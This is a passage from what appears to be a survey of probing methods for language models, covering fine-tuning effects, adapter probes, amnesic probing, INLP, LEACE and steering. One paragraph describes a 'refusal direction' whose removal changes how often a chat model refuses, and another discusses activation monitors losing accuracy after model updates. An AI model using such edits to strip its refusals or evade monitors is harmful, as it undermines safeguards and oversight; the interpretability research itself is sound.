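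These two studies, which Belinkov's review contrasts, measured different things. Tamkin and colleagues used linear probes on frozen layers. Lovering and colleagues computed their code lengths "without freezing any parameters", so their probe is a fine-tuned network, and its code length reflects how quickly the whole network learns a feature. Belinkov uses the same notation for this measure as for Voita and Titov's, which hides the difference.

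On the English sentences, the measure overlaps even more with the outcome. Lovering and colleagues measured the rule's code length by training a network to tell the first kind of sentence from the third, which is exactly the distinction the fine-tuned network has to learn to reject the shortcut. The correlation therefore shows that how fast a network learns each of two features on its own predicts which one it adopts when they compete. It doesn't show that frozen probes can predict the same thing. Lovering and colleagues also say that they haven't established that ease of extraction causes a network to use a feature.

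*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports that models also rely more on easily extracted features when they are fine-tuned with a reward instead of labelled examples. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) extends the idea by using description length to predict which features a learner will use at each dataset size.

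### Probing a network after fine-tuning

Networks trained on one task often keep information the task doesn't seem to need. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (inference), finding the answer to a question in a passage, and dependency parsing. They then froze each network and trained new MLP probes on it. The table gives the probes' F1 scores on the original BERT and the change after fine-tuning, with a random BERT for comparison.

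| Property | Original BERT | After inference | After questions | After parsing | Random BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 | −13.6 |
| Phrase types | 84.4 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 | −12.9 |
| Dependency labels | 95.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +0.2 | −18.2 |
| Semantic roles | 92.9 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 | −15.0 |
| Coreference | 95.7 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −6.2 |

Merchant and colleagues conclude that BERT kept its grammatical information after fine-tuning. Most of the changes in probing scores are small compared with the gap between BERT and a version with random weights, and many are no larger than the 0.7-point difference between repeated fine-tuning runs. But some are larger than they look because the scores started near 100. For example, fine-tuning on question answering increased the dependency-labeling score's distance from 100 from 4.5 points to 7.0.

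Fine-tuning mostly changed the representations in the top layers, though fine-tuning on parsing changed BERT from about layer 5 upwards. The representations also changed more on text like the fine-tuning data than on Wikipedia sentences. Earlier studies had found that networks fine-tuned for natural language inference often rely on shortcuts, such as how many words two sentences share. Merchant and colleagues suggest that such networks still contain the grammatical information but don't always use it.

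Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, found larger changes with linear probes on whole sentences. One probe detected whether two adjacent words had been swapped. Its input was either the vector of a special first token, which fine-tuning uses to classify the sentence, or the average of all the token vectors. The figures below are changes in the probe's accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over layers 7 to 12.

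| Fine-tuning task and input to the probe | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality, first token | +4.7 | +5.4 | +3.4 |
| Grammaticality, average | +1.5 | +1.7 | +0.7 |
| Sentiment, first token | −4.6 | −7.2 | −5.2 |
| Sentiment, average | −3.2 | −4.9 | −2.7 |

Most of the information about word order was in the networks before they were tuned to judge grammaticality. It was spread over the other tokens, and fine-tuning gathered it in the first one. Most of the gain disappeared when the probe read the average across tokens, and even the improved first token was not much better than the average from the original network. In RoBERTa, fine-tuning made the first token draw on more of the sentence in the last three layers.

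The losses after sentiment training are just as hard to interpret. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the networks had lost the information about word order or had stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) examines the geometry directly by grouping words with the same label into clusters whose regions don't overlap. If each label has only one cluster, a linear classifier can separate the labels perfectly. In the smallest BERT, fine-tuning on parts of speech cut the number of clusters from 3,936 to 20, while an MLP probe's accuracy rose only from 90.8% to 91.7%. Fine-tuning made the information much simpler to read but hardly increased how much of it the MLP could use.

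In the standard BERT, one cluster per label was already enough, and fine-tuning pushed the clusters further apart. But fine-tuning on one task could also push another task's labels closer together. Zhou and Srikumar probed for the function of prepositions, such as whether *in* expresses a place or a time. Fine-tuning on a closely related task raised the probe's accuracy from 87.8% to 88.5%. Fine-tuning on parts of speech lowered it to 83.2%, and all 40 function labels moved closer to their nearest neighbours. Part-of-speech tagging gives all these words the same tag, so it doesn't require the model to keep them apart. The labels were still linearly separable in the data used to find the clusters. A fall in a probe's accuracy on new examples therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the representations have lost the distinction, or even that it is no longer linear.

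These studies trained a new probe after fine-tuning, which is essential. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) also applied probes trained on the original BERT to fine-tuned versions. On layer 11 of a BERT fine-tuned for tagging, the old probe's score fell by 0.100, to 0.735. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) finds the same problem in probes used to monitor language models for things such as private data. Updating the model made the old probes less accurate, but retraining them recovered most of the lost accuracy. Fine-tuning had mainly moved the signal to a different direction in the activations.

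A probe may also detect a feature that the network has learned not to use. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) probed networks after training meant to stop them relying on shortcuts, such as the presence of a negative word, and found that the shortcuts had become easier to extract. Ease of extraction after fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to what a network uses, even if ease of extraction beforehand helps predict it.

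### Probes with adapters

Since 2025, several studies of large language models have trained a probe together with low-rank adapters (LoRA). An adapter leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds a correction to it, so the model uses W + AB, where A and B are thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a correction of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in full fine-tuning. Unlike a mask, however, an adapter can add new computations to the model.

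*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses a linear probe on a layer near the top of the model to detect invented names, dates and citations as the model writes. With the weights of Llama 3.3 70B frozen, the probe had an AUC of 0.87, meaning that it ranked an invented item above a genuine one 87% of the time. Adding adapters to the layers below the probe raised the AUC to 0.90. A method that samples several answers and compares their meanings scored 0.71.

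The adapters also change what the model writes, so Obeso and colleagues trained them on a combined loss:

total loss = (1 − λ) × probe loss + λ × penalty

The penalty is either the model's ordinary next-token prediction loss or the KL divergence between the original and adapted models' predictions. It limits changes to the model's output but still lets the adapters change the activations that the probe reads, which is the only way they can help the probe.

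For someone who wants a detector, the extra 0.03 is an improvement, but only the 0.87 counts as evidence about the original Llama. The adapters may have brought out information that a linear probe couldn't reach, or they may have learned from the labels what invented citations tend to look like. If an MLP probe trained on the frozen activations also reached 0.90, the adapters would not be needed to explain the gain.

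*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) makes a stronger claim for adapters. It hypothesises that small changes to the frozen weights give the most direct access to a model's knowledge. It describes its "LoRA probe" as learning the correction needed to predict how well the model will do on a task. By that description, a good prediction shows what the model can do once corrected. To draw conclusions about the uncorrected model, the experimenter would at least have to report the size of the correction.

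*HARISSA* (2026) combines both kinds of experiment. It trains adapters together with small output layers that predict whether the model's answer is correct, then discards those layers and fits new linear probes to the adapted model's activations. The model is frozen while these probes are trained, as in ordinary probing, but training the adapters has already made correctness easy to read from the activations. This suits *HARISSA*'s purpose, because the adapted model is the one people will use. Measuring how readable correctness was before adaptation would require a separate probe on the original model.

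## Does the model use what a probe finds?

A probe can predict a property perfectly from activations that have no effect on the network's output. Suppose one of a layer's 768 activations is 1 for verbs and 0 for all other words, and every later weight on that activation is zero. A linear probe would identify verbs with 100% accuracy, but setting the activation to zero would change none of the network's predictions.

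Trained networks can contain information they don't use, because information tends to survive unless removing it lowers the training loss. Even the untrained networks that Zhang and Bowman tested kept enough information about neighbouring words for a probe to identify them. To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers have trained networks on data where the property is useless, and have changed the activations of trained networks and measured the effect on the output.

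### Training where the property is useless

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They built control datasets from MultiNLI, a collection of 392,702 labelled sentence pairs. One kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, so tense can't help to tell implication from contradiction. Another kept only pairs with singular subjects (102,452 pairs), and a third kept only pairs with singular objects (43,178 pairs).

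For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on random MultiNLI samples of matching sizes. They then froze all the networks and trained small MLP probes on Conneau and colleagues' tasks, where random guessing is 50% accurate. Each cell below gives the probe's accuracy first on a network trained on a random sample, then on one trained on data in which the property never varied.

| Network | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
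|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 / 82.2 | 76.6 / 75.7 | 75.5 / 74.4 |
| LSTM, average of states | 82.9 / 82.8 | 79.5 / 78.8 | 76.1 / 75.5 |
| LSTM, maximum of states | 81.1 / 81.0 | 78.6 / 79.5 | 74.8 / 72.4 |
| LSTM, last state | 80.4 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 78.9 | 72.7 / 72.8 |

The largest difference is 2.6 points. Much of the information came from the GloVe word vectors that all these networks started with. When training started from random word vectors instead, the probes' accuracy on tense fell to between 61% and 64%, but whether tense had varied in the training data still made almost no difference.

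An artificial task gave the same result without relying on word vectors. An LSTM had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter *c* into half the strings at random, so it had no connection with the answer. A probe could still tell well above chance whether a string contained a *c*. Smaller LSTMs did the main task just as well but kept less information about the *c*, so spare capacity may partly explain why networks retain useless information. Zhang and Bowman's results suggest that an untrained LSTM might also have kept some information about the *c*.

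The networks in the tense experiment still saw some variation in tense. Only the main verbs had to be in the past tense, so other verbs in the same sentences could vary, and the rules that selected the sentences agreed with Conneau and colleagues' tense labels only 89% of the time. The design also shows only that a network didn't need the property during training, not whether a network trained on ordinary data uses it.

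### Erasing a property from a finished network

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether a model uses the information a probe finds. They reasoned that if BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, erasing that information from its representations should make its predictions worse.

Their erasing tool was iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had developed to remove information such as gender from word vectors. A linear probe with weights W depends on a representation h only through the weighted sums Wh. The nullspace of W is the set of vectors for which all these sums are zero. Projection replaces h with the nearest vector in that set:

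Ph = h − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹Wh

This form assumes that no row of W is a combination of the others. For a yes-or-no property, with a single weight vector w of length 1, it simplifies to h − (w·h)w. If h = (2, 1, 5) and w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), then w·h = 2 and the projected vector is (0.8, −0.6, 5). With the probe's weights, the weighted sum of this vector is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the probe can no longer use the vector to predict the property.

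One projection is rarely enough, because a new probe can usually find the property again along another direction. Amnesic probing therefore works as follows:

1. Run text through BERT and save the representations at one layer, with the property's label for each word.
2. Train a linear probe to predict the label, and project its directions out of the representations.
3. Repeat the second step on the projected representations until a new probe scores within one point of always guessing the most common label.
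4. Pass the projected representations through the rest of BERT.
5. Compare the words BERT now predicts with the words it predicted before.

This method erases only what a linear probe can detect. In *Null It Out*, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-biased and female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds of erasure, but an MLP still reached 85.0%.

The result is a counterfactual explanation because it compares BERT's actual prediction with the one it would have made for the same word in the same sentence if the representation had lacked the property. The counterfactual applies only to the representation, because every word in an English sentence has a part of speech.

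### Two controls

Deleting anything from a representation may harm the network's performance, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of directions chosen at random. If this does as much damage as erasing the property, they conclude that there is no evidence that the network uses the property.

Erasing a property may also remove others that correlate with it, such as a word's position in the sentence. To check for this, "Amnesic Probing" restores the true label by attaching 32 numbers that represent it to each projected vector, then retrains BERT's output layer. If word prediction recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage. The paper calls this control "selectivity", but it is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name. The paper argues that Hewitt and Liang's control task would not work here, because erasing whatever predicts arbitrary word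 labels erases the word's identity, which is what BERT is supposed to predict.

The second control is rather easy to pass. Attaching labels to intact vectors and retraining raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so the added labels and retraining can offset some damage unrelated to the property.

### What BERT's last layer uses

Elazar and colleagues first erased properties from the output of BERT's last layer, just before it predicts words. They did this with the word to be predicted visible in the input, as in most probing studies, and again with it masked, as in BERT's training. Before any erasure, BERT predicted about 94% of visible words and 57% to 58% of masked words correctly. Each cell of the table gives the result for visible words, then for masked ones.

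| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions erased | Words right, property erased | Words right, random directions erased | Words right, label returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 / 71.2 | 738 / 820 | 7.1 / 4.7 | 12.3 / 4.7 | 73.8 / 20.5 |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5 / 78.3 | 585 / 675 | 12.3 / 6.0 | 56.5 / 24.7 | 92.7 / 59.5 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3 / 84.4 | 264 / 240 | 61.9 / 33.3 | 89.7 / 54.6 | 97.3 / 66.5 |
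| Named entities | 93.5 / 90.7 | 133 / 95 | 83.1 / 48.4 | 92.6 / 56.9 | 96.1 / 60.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 / 85.5 | 36 / 35 | 94.2 / 56.9 | 93.8 / 57.5 | 97.0 / 61.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 / 83.2 | 22 / 52 | 94.3 / 56.2 | 93.9 / 57.3 | 96.9 / 60.8 |

Phrase boundaries are the best example of a property that probes can decode but the output doesn't depend on. Probes found them with 83% to 86% accuracy, compared with about 59% for guessing, but erasing them from visible words slightly improved BERT's predictions. Coarse parts of speech are the best example of a decodable property that the output does depend on. Erasing them from visible words lowered BERT's prediction accuracy by 32 points, while erasing the same number of random directions lowered it by 4 to 5 points.

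The dependency result is much weaker than the 87-point drop suggests. Reducing the probe to guessing required removing 738 of the representation's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much. For masked words, the procedure removed 820 directions, more than the representation has. Apparently nothing was left, because removing the property and removing random directions gave exactly the same accuracy. By Elazar and colleagues' own rule, that is no evidence that BERT uses dependency labels, although they list these labels among the properties that matter for word prediction.

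Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage. For visible words, the rank correlation across the six properties was within 0.1 of zero (p = 0.87). With only six properties, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.8. The ranking also uses total damage, which depends heavily on how many directions were deleted. Subtracting the damage from random deletions before ranking gives a correlation of about 0.58. So the study doesn't establish that probe accuracy is unrelated to use in general, though its phrase-boundary result does show that high accuracy doesn't guarantee use.

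The errors BERT made after coarse part-of-speech information was removed are more persuasive than the averages. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 16.6% on masked determiners and from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. BERT replaced *and* with *rotate*, and *of* with *say*. It predicted a noun or verb for 200 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks before the removal, and for 3,982 afterward. We would expect these errors if BERT had been using parts of speech to decide what kind of word to produce.

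### Erasing at earlier layers

When information is erased at an earlier layer, later layers can rebuild it. For visible words, BERT largely rebuilt coarse part-of-speech information erased from any of its first seven layers. New probes on the layers after the erasure were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual, compared with 17 to 46 points after erasures in the upper half of the network.

The layers where erasing a property most damaged word prediction, again compared with random deletions, depended on the property and on whether the word was masked. With the word visible, erasing coarse parts of speech did the most damage at layer 11, where the damage was 41 points, even though probes could recover these tags with over 80% accuracy from every layer. With the word masked, erasing them did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could recover the tags accurately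 only from layers near the top.

Elazar and colleagues found that erasing part-of-speech information from BERT had the largest effect at layer 11. They contrast this with the popular view that BERT handles parts of speech in its lower layers, which is based on where probes can extract them most easily. Their results show that the best layer for a probe need not be the layer where erasure matters most. But the peak may not mean that BERT uses parts of speech most at layer 11. Later layers can repair the damage from an early erasure, and only one layer remains after layer 11.

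The layer results also qualify the finding about phrase boundaries. Erasing phrase boundaries from the middle layers, around layers 5 to 7, made BERT somewhat worse at predicting masked words. BERT may use phrase boundaries in those layers but no longer rely on them by the time it predicts a word.

### Nudging an LSTM towards the right verb

Erasing a property shows how much worse a network performs without it. Changing the property's value allows a more specific test, because the experimenter can predict which way the output should change.

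*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) studied subject-verb agreement in an LSTM language model. In "The guards of the museum record the visit", the singular noun *museum* can lead a model to give *records* a higher probability than *record*. The study trained linear probes to predict from the LSTM's activations whether the verb should be singular or plural. In sentences where the LSTM later chose the wrong verb form, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared, than in sentences where it chose correctly.

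They therefore paused the LSTM just after the subject and adjusted its activations to reduce the probe's error:

h ← h − 0.5 × (gradient of the probe's loss with respect to h)

The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to h increases the loss fastest, so subtracting it from h moves the probe's prediction towards the correct number. The LSTM then processed the rest of the sentence. It gave the correct verb the higher probability in 85.4% of the original sentences, up from 78.1%, and in 75.6% of nonsense versions, up from 70.7%. Its predictions for other words hardly changed.

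Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the probes picked up features the LSTM actually uses, because nudging its activations towards the correct grammatical number improved its accuracy. The evidence is thinner than the percentage gains suggest. The LSTM got three more of the 41 original sentences right, and 18 more of the 369 nonsense sentences. It would have been useful to also nudge the activations towards the wrong number and see whether errors increased.

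### Editing a sentence's structure

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used sentences with two valid readings. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the missing verb is *were* if she saw both the boy and the dog falling, and *was* if *the dog* begins a new clause. They trained probes to predict the syntax tree from BERT's representations. They then changed the representations by gradient descent until the probe's predicted tree matched one of the readings, and had BERT fill in the missing verb.

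The effect of the edits depended on the probe. With a three-layer probe for the distances between words in the syntax tree, edits towards the plural reading made plural verbs more likely than edits towards the singular reading did, across layers 4 to 21 of a 24-layer BERT. A probe for each word's depth in the tree was also accurate, but edits based on it had no consistent effect. Tucker and colleagues concluded that BERT uses something like tree distances. They found no such effect in a BERT fine-tuned to answer questions, even though probes recovered syntax from it just as well.

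A follow-up, *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022), showed that this negative result could have been false. Two activations might both indicate which reading is correct, while the later layers use only the first. If a probe learns to read only the second, editing the second until the probe changes its answer leaves the network's output unchanged. The paper found signs of such redundancy in BERT. In the fourth layer, one half of each vector held an estimated 2.2 nats of information about a word's depth in the tree and the other half 2.6, while the whole vector held only 2.7.

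They responded by applying dropout to the probe's inputs during training. Because random inputs are missing each time, the probe has to learn to use every copy of the information. Edits made with these probes changed the question-answering model's answers in the expected direction, and the depth probe now worked on ordinary BERT as well. The dropout probes were slightly worse at predicting syntax trees, so better parsing can't explain their larger effects.

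This only partly overturns the earlier finding. The 2022 experiments used a smaller BERT and trained the probes for longer, which by itself made the effect of an ordinary distance probe larger. The effects were largest for sentences such as "I saw the men and the women were tall", a type the 2021 study hadn't tried on its question-answering model, and smaller for the two types it had. Tucker and colleagues still found no effect in two models trained for natural language inference, where no edit shifted the predicted probabilities by more than one percentage point. But those models predicted "entailment" for every test prompt, so their probabilities may have been too extreme for any edit to shift them noticeably.

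This problem affects amnesic probing less, because after one round removes a copy of the information, the next probe can find another. Repeating this until no linear probe works should remove every linear copy at that layer, but the repetition can also delete hundreds of directions.

### Mirror images

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations on Agreement Prediction*, turned INLP into a method for editing, called AlterRep. INLP finds perpendicular directions w₁, w₂ and so on, each of which helps to predict a yes-or-no property. If each has length 1 and Ph is the part of the representation that INLP would leave behind, the two edited versions are

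h⁺ = Ph + α Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ

h⁻ = Ph − α Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ

All the probes classify h⁺ as having the property and h⁻ as lacking it, and the rest of the representation stays the same. In the earlier example, with α = 1, h⁺ is the original vector (2, 1, 5) and h⁻ is its mirror image, (−0.4, −2.2, 5). A larger α moves both versions further from the boundary. The BERT experiments used eight directions and α = 4.

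The property was whether a word lies inside a relative clause. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb is outside the clause, so it should agree with *skater*. If BERT uses this property, editing its representation to place the verb inside the clause should make it more likely to predict *are*, which agrees with *officers*.

That happened in layers 5 to 8 of the 12-layer BERT. The average probability of the wrong verb rose from 8% by up to 14 percentage points. The opposite edit had little room to help and lowered the probability by at most 2 points. But among sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong verb, that edit lowered the probability by up to 16 points.

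The controls are unusually good. Edits along random directions caused only small changes that did not match the predicted pattern. Edits along the learned directions made no significant difference when both nouns had the same number, or when the sentence had no relative clause. All the sentences used to learn the directions were in the past tense, where most English verbs don't show number, so the edits probably didn't change number directly. Directions learned from one kind of relative clause also affected sentences with another kind, though less strongly.

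Probes were over 90% accurate at detecting whether a word was inside a relative clause at every layer above the input vectors. But only edits to this information in the middle layers changed the verb as English grammar predicts. Probe accuracy alone would have shown little difference between those layers and the rest.

### Do these studies disagree?

Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that probes can identify features a network uses, and Elazar and colleagues concluded that they don't always do so. Belinkov contrasts these conclusions, but both can be true. An LSTM used the agreement information a probe found, while BERT apparently didn't use the phrase boundaries a probe found at its last layer. Elazar and colleagues also found properties that the model did use, most clearly parts of speech, and AlterRep found that a single property was used at some layers but not at others.

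Erasing a property tests whether the network needs it, while editing tests whether changing it is enough to change the output. Editing can change the output even when erasing does not, for instance if the network can recover the erased property from neighbouring words. An edit may also produce a representation that never occurs with ordinary text, in which case the network's response may reveal little about how it normally works. AlterRep's largest edits, with α = 8, began to cause errors even in sentences without relative clauses.

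Negative results from either approach are harder to interpret. Linear methods can miss information that later layers use nonlinearly, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge for AlterRep.

### Steering large language models

In large language models, the most common version of the editing test is steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs:

h̃ = h + αv

The vector v can be the weight vector of a linear probe, but it is more often the difference between the model's average activations in two situations. Barez and colleagues recommend steering as a causal test for probes. They argue that if adding v reliably changes the behaviour in question, the model's output depends on that part of the representation.

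Arditi and colleagues (2024) computed a "refusal direction" by taking a chat model's average activations on requests it refuses and subtracting its average on requests it should comply with. Researchers can project activations onto this direction at each layer, much as a linear probe does, to see where information about refusal is present. They can then test whether the model uses the direction by adding or removing it, which can strongly change how often the model refuses.

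Barez and colleagues warn that a successful steering vector may affect several features at once, or produce the behaviour through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. A direction found on one set of prompts may also fail on another. The strongest evidence that a model uses a probe's direction would therefore combine both kinds of test. Erasing the direction would impair the behaviour, and edits in opposite directions along it would change the behaviour in opposite ways, while random directions of the same size would have neither effect.

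## Does erasing a property remove that property and nothing else?

Erasure can remove too little, leaving the property in a form the network can still use. The network then behaves as before, and an amnesic test wrongly suggests that it never used the property. Erasure can also remove too much and damage other features. This worsens the network's predictions even if the network never used the property, so the test wrongly suggests that it did. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the eraser in the original amnesic experiments, can fail in both ways at once.

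### When the probe's direction is wrong

INLP deletes the directions that a linear probe uses, assuming that they represent the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can fail even under ideal conditions. They assume that some activations represent only the property and predict it perfectly, while the others represent only what the network needs for its main task. A probe could then get every answer right without the task activations. But training tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, the one farthest from the nearest examples. If the task activations also separate those examples, using them widens the margin, so the probe gives them some weight.

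For example, suppose a network decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and an experimenter wants to erase information about whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as *never*. The first of two activations is 1 for contradictions and −1 otherwise, and the network's answer depends only on its sign. The second activation is positive if there is a negation word and negative if there isn't.

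| Sentence pair | Before erasure | After one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, negation word | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| No contradiction, negation word | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| No contradiction, no negation word | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Contradiction, no negation word | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

A probe that used only the second activation would have a margin of 1. A probe that gives both activations equal weight also classifies every pair correctly, and its margin is 1.41, so training favours it. Projecting out this probe's direction sets the first activation to zero for two of the four kinds of pair. The network is then right only half the time on those pairs, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 75% if all four kinds are equally common. Someone running an amnesic test would conclude from this drop that the network used negation, although it never did. A new probe can still predict negation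 for the other two kinds of pair. The next round of INLP removes the only direction left, so the activations no longer carry any information.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on four classifiers, each trained to ignore a property by using only examples in which that property never varied. One detected contradictions in MultiNLI and was trained to ignore the presence of negation words. Two classified tweets, one ignoring the author's gender and the other the author's race. The fourth detected number words in artificial texts and was trained to ignore text length. Erasing these properties with INLP should therefore not have affected the classifiers, but it eventually reduced accuracy on the artificial task to chance. It did the same to the MultiNLI classifier whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for erasure, and it cut accuracy on the tweets to below 60%.

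Stopping erasure early does not solve the problem. When the label and the length agreed in 80% of the artificial texts, accuracy began to drop at the seventh round of erasure. By then, changing a text's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, so erasure had made the classifier depend on length, the property it was meant to remove.

Elazar and colleagues' random-deletion control would probably not detect this error, because random directions would mostly avoid the task activations that a probe's directions overlap with. Their other control, which gives the true label back to the network, is more promising because, in the example above, adding a label for whether there is a negation word would not restore the lost information about contradictions.

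Kumar and colleagues also tested adversarial training, in which a network learns its task while learning to make a probe for the property fail. On MultiNLI this reduced but did not eliminate the classifier's reliance on negation words, and on the tweets it made no significant difference. When they started from a MultiNLI classifier that ignored negation words, adversarial training made it rely on them.

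### Making the means equal

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) introduces least-squares concept erasure, which erases a property without training a probe. The paper calls a property linearly guarded if no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, for cross-entropy or any other convex loss. The method relies on the paper's proof that a property is linearly guarded exactly when every class has the same mean representation.

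A linear probe's average output over a class equals its output at the class's mean. With a convex loss, the average loss over the class can't be lower than the loss at that average output (Jensen's inequality). If all classes have the same mean, they also have the same average output, so always giving that output does at least as well as the probe. If the means differ, a probe can lower its cross-entropy by giving a little weight to the direction in which they differ.

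LEACE equalises the means with the formula

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average representation. W whitens the data, rescaling it so that every direction has the same variance and no two activations are correlated. P projects onto the directions in which the whitened class means differ, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. LEACE subtracts the result from x. Of all the linear maps (plus a constant) that guard the property, this one has the smallest average squared distance between old and new representations. This holds even if the experimenter weights changes in some directions more heavily than others.

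For a yes-or-no property, let δ be the difference between the two class means and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. The formula becomes

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

In the example, the class means are (0, 2) with a negation word and (0, −2) without one. Mean projection, an older and simpler method, deletes the directions in which the class means differ. This sets the second activation to zero, and the average squared change is 5. LEACE keeps the part of the second activation that the first one predicts. It turns (1, 1) into (1, −1) and (−1, 3) into (−1, 1), and the average squared change is 4. INLP's two rounds bring the average squared change to 6, and INLP is the only one of the three methods that changes the network's answers.

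Ravfogel and colleagues introduced another alternative to INLP, called RLACE, in 2022. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as a game in which a linear predictor is trained to recover the property and a projection of limited rank is trained to prevent this. Belrose and colleagues compared INLP, RLACE and LEACE by erasing gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Only LEACE brought linear probes down to chance with a small edit, though RLACE came close. LEACE was also about 100 times faster, because it computes the edit directly instead of searching for it. A classifier's accuracy at predicting people's professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3% after the LEACE edit.

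Making the class means equal can also alter useful features that are correlated with the property. If contradiction and negation go together 80% of the time, a representation that contained only the contradiction feature would still let a linear probe predict negation with 80% accuracy. LEACE must therefore alter the contradiction feature too. Driving probes down to chance is the wrong goal for an experimenter who wants to remove only negation. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a variant called SPLINCE keeps the linear guarantee while preserving the covariance between the representation and the labels of the main task. This protects one chosen task, but the network may also use features that those labels don't cover.

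### Amnesic probing, repeated

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the original experiments on BERT's last layer. The table shows the percentage of visible words that BERT predicted correctly after each kind of erasure. Without erasure, the figure was 94.1%.

| Property and eraser | Directions erased | Property erased | Random directions erased |
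|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels, INLP | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Dependency labels, mean projection | 41 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Dependency labels, LEACE | 41 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Fine parts of speech, INLP | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| Fine parts of speech, mean projection | 45 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Fine parts of speech, LEACE | 45 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Coarse parts of speech, INLP | 240 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Coarse parts of speech, mean projection | 12 | 86.9 | 94.1 |
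| Coarse parts of speech, LEACE | 12 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

The conclusion about dependency labels changed most, because INLP had deleted nearly the whole representation. With erasers that delete less, removing these labels lowers performance by 7 to 15 points more than removing random directions does. For masked words, where the original experiment had found no difference, the difference is now 8 to 12 points.

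The original finding that BERT uses fine part-of-speech tags did not replicate with INLP, because the procedure ran for more rounds and random deletions lowered accuracy even more than targeted ones. The finding did hold with mean projection and LEACE, but accuracy dropped by 23 to 29 points instead of 82. Removing coarse tags also still lowered accuracy, but by 4 to 7 points instead of 32. The errors were again mainly on function words. Accuracy on determiners fell by 68 points with either method, although judging by the percentages, the sample probably included only a few dozen determiners.

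Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not obtain the data for named entities and phrase boundaries. They argue that this gap matters little because INLP had given no clear results for those properties. That reasoning is weak, because INLP gave no clear result for dependency labels either. The original conclusion about phrase boundaries is still probably safe, because even INLP did almost no harm when it was used to erase them.

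The gentler methods give different effect sizes. Mean projection and LEACE both prevent linear probes from recovering a property, but erasing dependency labels hurts BERT's performance twice as much with mean projection. Neither figure exactly measures the effect of dependency labels on BERT, though LEACE's is probably closer because it changes the representation less.

Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech tags from one BERT layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 11, as in the original study, so the peak at layer 11 is not an artefact of INLP.

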